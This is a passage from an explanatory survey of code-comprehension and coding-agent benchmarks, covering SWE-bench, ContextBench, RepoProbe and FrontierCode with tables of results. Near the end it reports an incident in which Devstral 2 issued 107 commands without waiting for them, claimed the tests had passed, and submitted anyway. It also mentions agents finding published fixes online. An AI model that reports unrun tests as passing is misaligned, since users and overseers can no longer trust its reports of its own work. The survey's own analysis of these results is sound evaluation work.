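A model can sometimes predict a loop's result by finding a rule instead of following each pass, which it can't do for a chain of unrelated functions. In an example from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the loop runs 5 times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points lower on longer runs than on shorter ones, a far smaller drop than a constant loss per pass would produce.

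*CodeGlance* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the number of familiar library functions in a program increased. The trend was uneven for functions the models had never seen, perhaps because several unknown calls gave clues about one another.

The strongest models may lose little accuracy on short programs as the number of decisions grows. Spiess and colleagues counted how many decisions, such as `if` statements, a program makes on a given input. Average accuracy across their 14 models dropped sharply by the third decision, but Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall.

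Recent models still make more errors on text documents when the chain of dependencies is longer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups when the evidence was easy to find. GLM's score fell to 82.3% with four look-ups, and Claude Fable scored 68.0% with four when the evidence was buried. The test has only 41 questions, and the number of look-ups is the designers' estimate, so exactly how accuracy declines as look-ups increase is uncertain.

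Each added dependency seems to reduce performance by more than the last when a model must work through several different steps in one go, and by a more constant amount when it can finish each step before starting the next. A benchmark that forbids reasoning will therefore exaggerate the effect of longer chains on current models.

### Whether following a chain predicts good edits

*DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared following dependency chains with coding on 2,683 repositories in eight languages. In the ordering task, the model receives several files and must list each one after the files it depends on. The correct order comes from the import statements. For the invoice program, a single import line is enough to show that `pricing.py` comes before `invoice.py`. A model could get this right without reading `apply_discount` or noticing that prices are in cents.

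In the editing task, the model adds a feature across a chain of two to four files. GPT-4o proposed the features and wrote reference solutions, which human annotators corrected. Another language model graded each answer against the reference, without running the code. The four-file chains also had longer inputs than the two-file chains, averaging 32,423 tokens compared with 21,453, so a lower score on them would not show that depth alone was the cause.

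Du and colleagues conclude that models that are good at ordering also excel at editing. The relationship is less clear when their published scores are averaged over the eight languages.

| Model | Ordering files | Editing files |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.1 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.6 | 39.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 45.7 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3 | 47.4 |
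| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 12.1 | 28.9 |

Phi-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally good at ordering files, but Claude scored more than twice as high on the edits. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rarely put the files in the correct order but edited them better than Phi-4 did.

Models can rank differently even on two chain-following tasks that use the same repositories. When the prompts contained only relevant files, the ranking of the seven RepoReasoner models on predicting values had a correlation of just 0.18 with their ranking on listing files (by a score that combines precision and recall). For example, the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was the worst at predicting values but third best at listing files. With only seven models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower.

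## What changes when an agent chooses what to read

In most of the experiments so far, a benchmark builder decided which code the model would see. Most coding models now work as agents and search the repository themselves, so they can work on a project far larger than their context window.

Suppose `invoice_total` adds 5 instead of 500, and a customer reports that delivery cost 5 cents instead of $5. The agent has to find the relevant code, perhaps by searching for "delivery" and then following the import from `invoice.py` to `pricing.py`. It has to understand that the program stores amounts in cents, and then change the 5 to 500 without breaking anything else.

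Any of these steps can go wrong. The agent may edit an outdated copy of the invoice code, overlook the unit, or add the right charge once per item. As in version B, a benchmark that only runs the tests records the same failure in each case.

### How much reading SWE-bench requires

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang, et al., 2023) set the format that many agent benchmarks follow. The model receives a complete codebase and the text of a GitHub issue, which averages 195 words, and must produce a patch. The patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and all the tests for that task pass. At least one of those tests failed before the developers' own fix, and a median of 51 others check that the rest of the project still works.

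The codebases average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. At ten tokens per line, that is about 4.4 million tokens, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's window. The developers' fixes change an average of 1.7 files, 3 functions and 32.8 lines, or about one line in 13,000. The largest fix changed 5,888 lines, and a few big fixes like that raise the average, so the typical fix is probably smaller.

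A small fix takes little writing but may still take a lot of reading. Changing 5 to 500 edits one line, but the reason for the change is in another file. Jimenez and colleagues first gave models the full text of every file that the developers' fix had changed, and then only the changed lines with 15 lines on either side. With the shorter text, Claude 2's success rate rose from 4.8% to 5.9%, and GPT-4's from 1.3% to 3.4%. For the few issues these models could solve, the surrounding 30 lines were usually enough. We can learn little from this result about the other 94% or more, which may have needed wider reading.

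The experiment also used a keyword search to choose the files for the model. When Jimenez and colleagues filled a 27,000-token prompt this way, the search found none of the files to change in almost half of the tasks. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the files that needed changing included in the prompt from 30% to 51%, yet Claude 2 solved fewer issues (1.22% instead of 1.96%). Claude 2 is long out of date, but agents face the same trade-off between missing a file and reading too much.

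### Recording what an agent reads

*ContextBench* (2026) measures how well agents find the relevant code during a normal repair task. Its 1,136 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks and cover 66 repositories in eight languages. The selection favours tasks that few agents had solved and tasks whose fixes touch many scattered files. For each task, experienced developers started from the known fix and traced the code it depends on, marking only what someone would need to resolve the issue. They then gave GPT-5 just the marked code and asked for five patches. If none passed the tests, other annotators redid the marking, and after three failed rounds the annotators agreed on a version.

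The code that annotators marked averages 4 files, 20 functions or classes, and 460 lines per task. The Python tasks average 225 marked lines, about seven times as many lines as the average SWE-bench fix changes. The 460 lines come to about 4,600 tokens, which would have fit in the context windows of 2023 models. An agent doesn't have the fix that the annotators had, so it has to read more code than this to learn which lines matter.

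While an agent works, the benchmark's software logs the file and line numbers of all the code it opens. Before submitting its patch, the agent must also list the code it used. The software compares the agent's code with the marked code by recall and precision, the measures that RepoReasoner uses for its file lists, and by F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

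It does this for files, blocks (whole functions and classes) and lines. Suppose the annotators mark six lines in the invoice program: the three lines of `invoice_total`, the two lines of `apply_discount` and the comment about whole cents. An agent that lists only `invoice.py`, which has ten lines, has found one of two files and three of six lines. Its recall is 50% for both files and lines, but its precision is 100% for files and 30% for lines, so its F1 is 67% for files and 37.5% for lines. The block score ignores the comment because it is outside any function, although the correct solution depends on it.

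The table shows results on a subset of 500 tasks. The first five rows compare agent programs that all use GPT-5. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, searches with ordinary command-line tools, while the others add special search interfaces, similarity search or a map of how the code is connected. The last three rows show mini-SWE-agent with other models.

| Agent and model | File F1 | Block F1 | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Tasks solved |
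|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 63.4% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| Agentless, GPT-5 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 54.4% | 28.5% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 20.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 46.3% | 19.0% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 40.3% | 28.5% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 23.1% | 51.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.4% | 42.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 34.4% | 53.0% |
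| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 31.1% | 36.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 61.5% | 42.2% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 33.2% | 40.2% |

The simplest agent found code at least as well as the elaborate ones by most of these measures, and *ContextBench* concludes that current agents may be over-engineered. Agentless has a higher line F1, but that score is probably not comparable with the others. It exactly matches the F1 calculated from Agentless's average precision and recall, whereas the other scores are lower than that calculation would give, as averages of per-task F1 scores usually are.

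The elaborate agents still solved about as many tasks. Prometheus had the lowest line precision and solved the most, although its lead of four points over mini-SWE-agent is small for 500 tasks. Among the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision and the lowest recall, and solved the fewest tasks. Irrelevant code costs money and distracts the model, but a missing fact can make a correct fix impossible. Recall therefore probably matters more, though the four models differ in too many other ways to prove it.

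### Code opened and code used

Agents often opened marked code and then left it off their final lists. *ContextBench* calls the gap the usage drop:

usage drop = 1 − (marked code in the final list) / (marked code the agent opened)

The drop was 17.9% for GPT-5, 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.5% for Devstral 2. The paper attributes it to agents failing to retain or use what they have found, and links the large drops for Gemini and Devstral to their low success rates.

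However, "used" here means what the agent reported using. Suppose an agent opens both invoice files, reads the rule about cents, correctly changes 5 to 500, and lists only `invoice_total`. It has listed three of the six marked lines, so its usage drop is 50%, although it used the rule. The instructions also tell the agent to leave comments and documentation off the list. A model that writes short lists will therefore seem to forget more than it does.

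The recall figures in the table have the same weakness, because they also come from the final list. Dividing them by the share of code each model kept roughly estimates how much of the marked code it had opened. If the usage drop refers to lines, Devstral 2 opened about 72% of the marked lines, close to Claude's 73% and GPT-5's 74%, and Gemini opened about 55%. On that reading, Devstral found the code nearly as well as the stronger models and solved fewer tasks for some other reason.

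Three of the paper's case studies show where agents went wrong, and each involves a different step.

- **Finding.** Agentless had to fix a Django error with the code E028. It picked ten files, but not `model_checks.py`, which produces the error. The issue mentioned database tables, so the agent went to the code that defines tables and changed the wrong thing.
- **Understanding.** Prometheus worked on Requests, a library for fetching web pages, and found the right class. It read two of the class's methods but not the one that creates a new object, then passed that method a kind of input it does not accept. The patch broke 26 tests.
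- **Changing.** OpenHands had to fix a time-zone bug that affected several database systems. It searched for a function name that exists only in the MySQL code and repaired only that part. It had reproduced the same bug in SQLite and had seen the folders for SQLite and Oracle in a file listing.

The steps are hard to separate even here. Prometheus misunderstood the class because it had not read all of it, and OpenHands made an incomplete change because its search was too narrow. All three patches would simply count as failures in a pass rate.

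### Testing finding and understanding separately

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests only the step of finding the relevant files. Each problem consists of a repository at a particular point in its history, a query and the set of correct files. The score depends on whether those files appear near the top of a ranked list. Another measure counts how much of the correct code fits within a fixed number of tokens. Some queries have no correct file, so a system that always returns something loses marks.

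Some queries include a stack trace, the list of calls that led to an error, which often names the faulty file. *Agent Retrieval Bench* keeps these traces because programmers have them too. *RepoProbe* treats them as a shortcut that lets a model go straight to a suspicious file without understanding the project. Both choices are reasonable, since a trace makes a repair task realistic but makes success weaker evidence of comprehension.

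*RepoProbe* therefore takes its questions from GitHub Discussions instead of bug reports. Users there ask how a project works or why it behaves in a certain way. From 5,233 answered threads, the researchers kept 500 questions about 50 repositories, all created since January 2024. Language models did most of the filtering and rewriting. Human experts then rejected more than half of the candidates they inspected, mainly because a model could answer them without really understanding the repository. The projects average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines. Every model worked as an agent in Claude Code.

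Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a checklist for each question, based on the answer that the project's maintainers or the person asking had accepted, and then graded answers against it. Each checklist gives nine marks in total for one to four technical points and one mark for clarity. The grader must write a reason before choosing a mark from a fixed set. In five repeated gradings, the standard deviation of three models' scores was 1.5 to 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 when the same grader gave overall ratings. Consistent marks can still be wrong, though, and a correct answer that differs from the accepted one may lose points.

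GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 20 models, at 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 60.4%. Fluent explanations were much more common than complete ones. GPT-5.2 earned 84.7% of the marks for clarity but only 60.3% of those for technical points, and no model answered more than 27.5% of the questions perfectly.

The researchers also sorted answers that scored below 60% by what went wrong. The percentages suggest about 100 answers per model.

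| What went wrong | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Found the code but misinterpreted it | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% |
| Gave a vague or incomplete explanation | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| Proposed edits instead of explaining | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Referred to things that do not exist | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Misinterpretation was more common than missing files for all three models. This is the most direct evidence here that understanding, not just search, limits current agents. However, Gemini 3 Flash assigned the categories, and the researchers report checking by hand only the answers in the "edits" row. A model could also have given a vague answer because it had missed a file.

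One answer in the "edits" row concerns adk-python, a toolkit for building agents. A user asked for a setting to choose where the program saves its logs, because on Windows it crashed while creating a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). GPT-5.2 planned the new setting in detail. The maintainer chose to copy the file instead of linking to it, since changing the location would not prevent the crash. GPT-5.2 followed the user's literal request, and a test that checked only whether the setting existed would have passed its solution.

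### Wider tasks and stricter grading

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a repair and feature benchmark with larger changes. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spend over 40 hours on each task. In the previous version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent received one issue and the repository, worked alone, and had its patch graded by hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defines as faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change. A patch that fails one of these criteria scores zero for the task.

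The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one. But the new tasks also have 43% more blockers, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the wider changes.

A rough calculation, like the earlier one for multi-function problems, estimates the effect of grading. If the score were a plain pass rate and every blocker carried the same independent risk of failure, 43% more blockers would turn a score of s into s^1.43.

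| Model | Version 1.1 | Expected from extra blockers alone | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 42.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 40.7% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 34.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 34.5% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 37.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

For the two strongest models, stricter grading could explain the whole fall. The other four lost 6 to 13 points more than the calculation predicts, perhaps because they are worse at handling changes across many files, or because the new blockers are harder than the old ones. The calculation probably overstates the effect of grading, since a patch that misses one blocker is likely to miss others.

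Scores have already risen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 49.1% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Some of the new criteria come closer to testing comprehension than a larger patch does. Cognition groups them under "thoroughness", meaning unstated conditions that an agent can infer from the prompt and the codebase. In one example, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and the agent should also fix the same bug in a parallel part. OpenHands failed in this way when it fixed the MySQL code but not the SQLite code. Version B of the invoice task has a similar structure. However, the published score combines these criteria with all the others, so it does not show how often models miss them.

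### Whether long-input tests still matter

Search arguably makes tests of very long inputs less relevant, because choosing the right few hundred lines matters more than keeping track of a million tokens. An average SWE-bench codebase does not fit in a context window, and agents read only a small part of it. In *ContextBench*, GPT-5 opened about 700 lines per task, in roughly six steps of 119 lines each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened about 200. That is a few thousand tokens at most, while LoCoBench's longest scenarios are meant to reach a million. In Raju and colleagues' test, GPT-5-nano did far better as an agent than when given a single long prompt.

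An agent that chooses what to read can still end up with a long context, because its window fills up with its own commands, their output and its earlier replies. Agents also reread code. On average, 71% of the code that Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened at each step was code it had already seen, compared with 49% for GPT-5. A search returns only what matches it, so to fix every copy of a bug, an agent needs some idea of where else the bug might be. A model that could take in the whole project accurately would have an advantage there.

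Search also makes comprehension harder to observe. With a fixed prompt, a researcher knows what the model saw and can rerun the test with one file removed. An agent that can't open `pricing.py` may look for the unit somewhere else, so removing the file changes how it searches as well as what it knows. The agent can also replace understanding with trial and error, by running the program, seeing a total of 3155 and trying different charges until the total looks right. With internet access, it may find the published fix. FrontierCode 1.1 gives zero to runs that consulted sources containing the solution.

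Memorization is a further problem, since models have trained on many of the projects in these benchmarks. *ContextBench* describes a run in which Devstral 2 wrote 107 commands in a single reply without waiting for any to run. It claimed that the tests had passed, then submitted its work after the program rejected the reply. The paper suggests that the model had seen SWE-bench tasks in training. A log of those commands would list files that the model had never opened.

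Still, a log of an agent's commands shows what it opened before each edit, which a single prompt cannot show. If an agent changes the delivery charge to 500 before it opens `pricing.py`, it probably guessed the unit or remembered it. If it opens the file first, the evidence of comprehension is stronger but not conclusive, because the model may have missed the comment and taken the unit from somewhere else.
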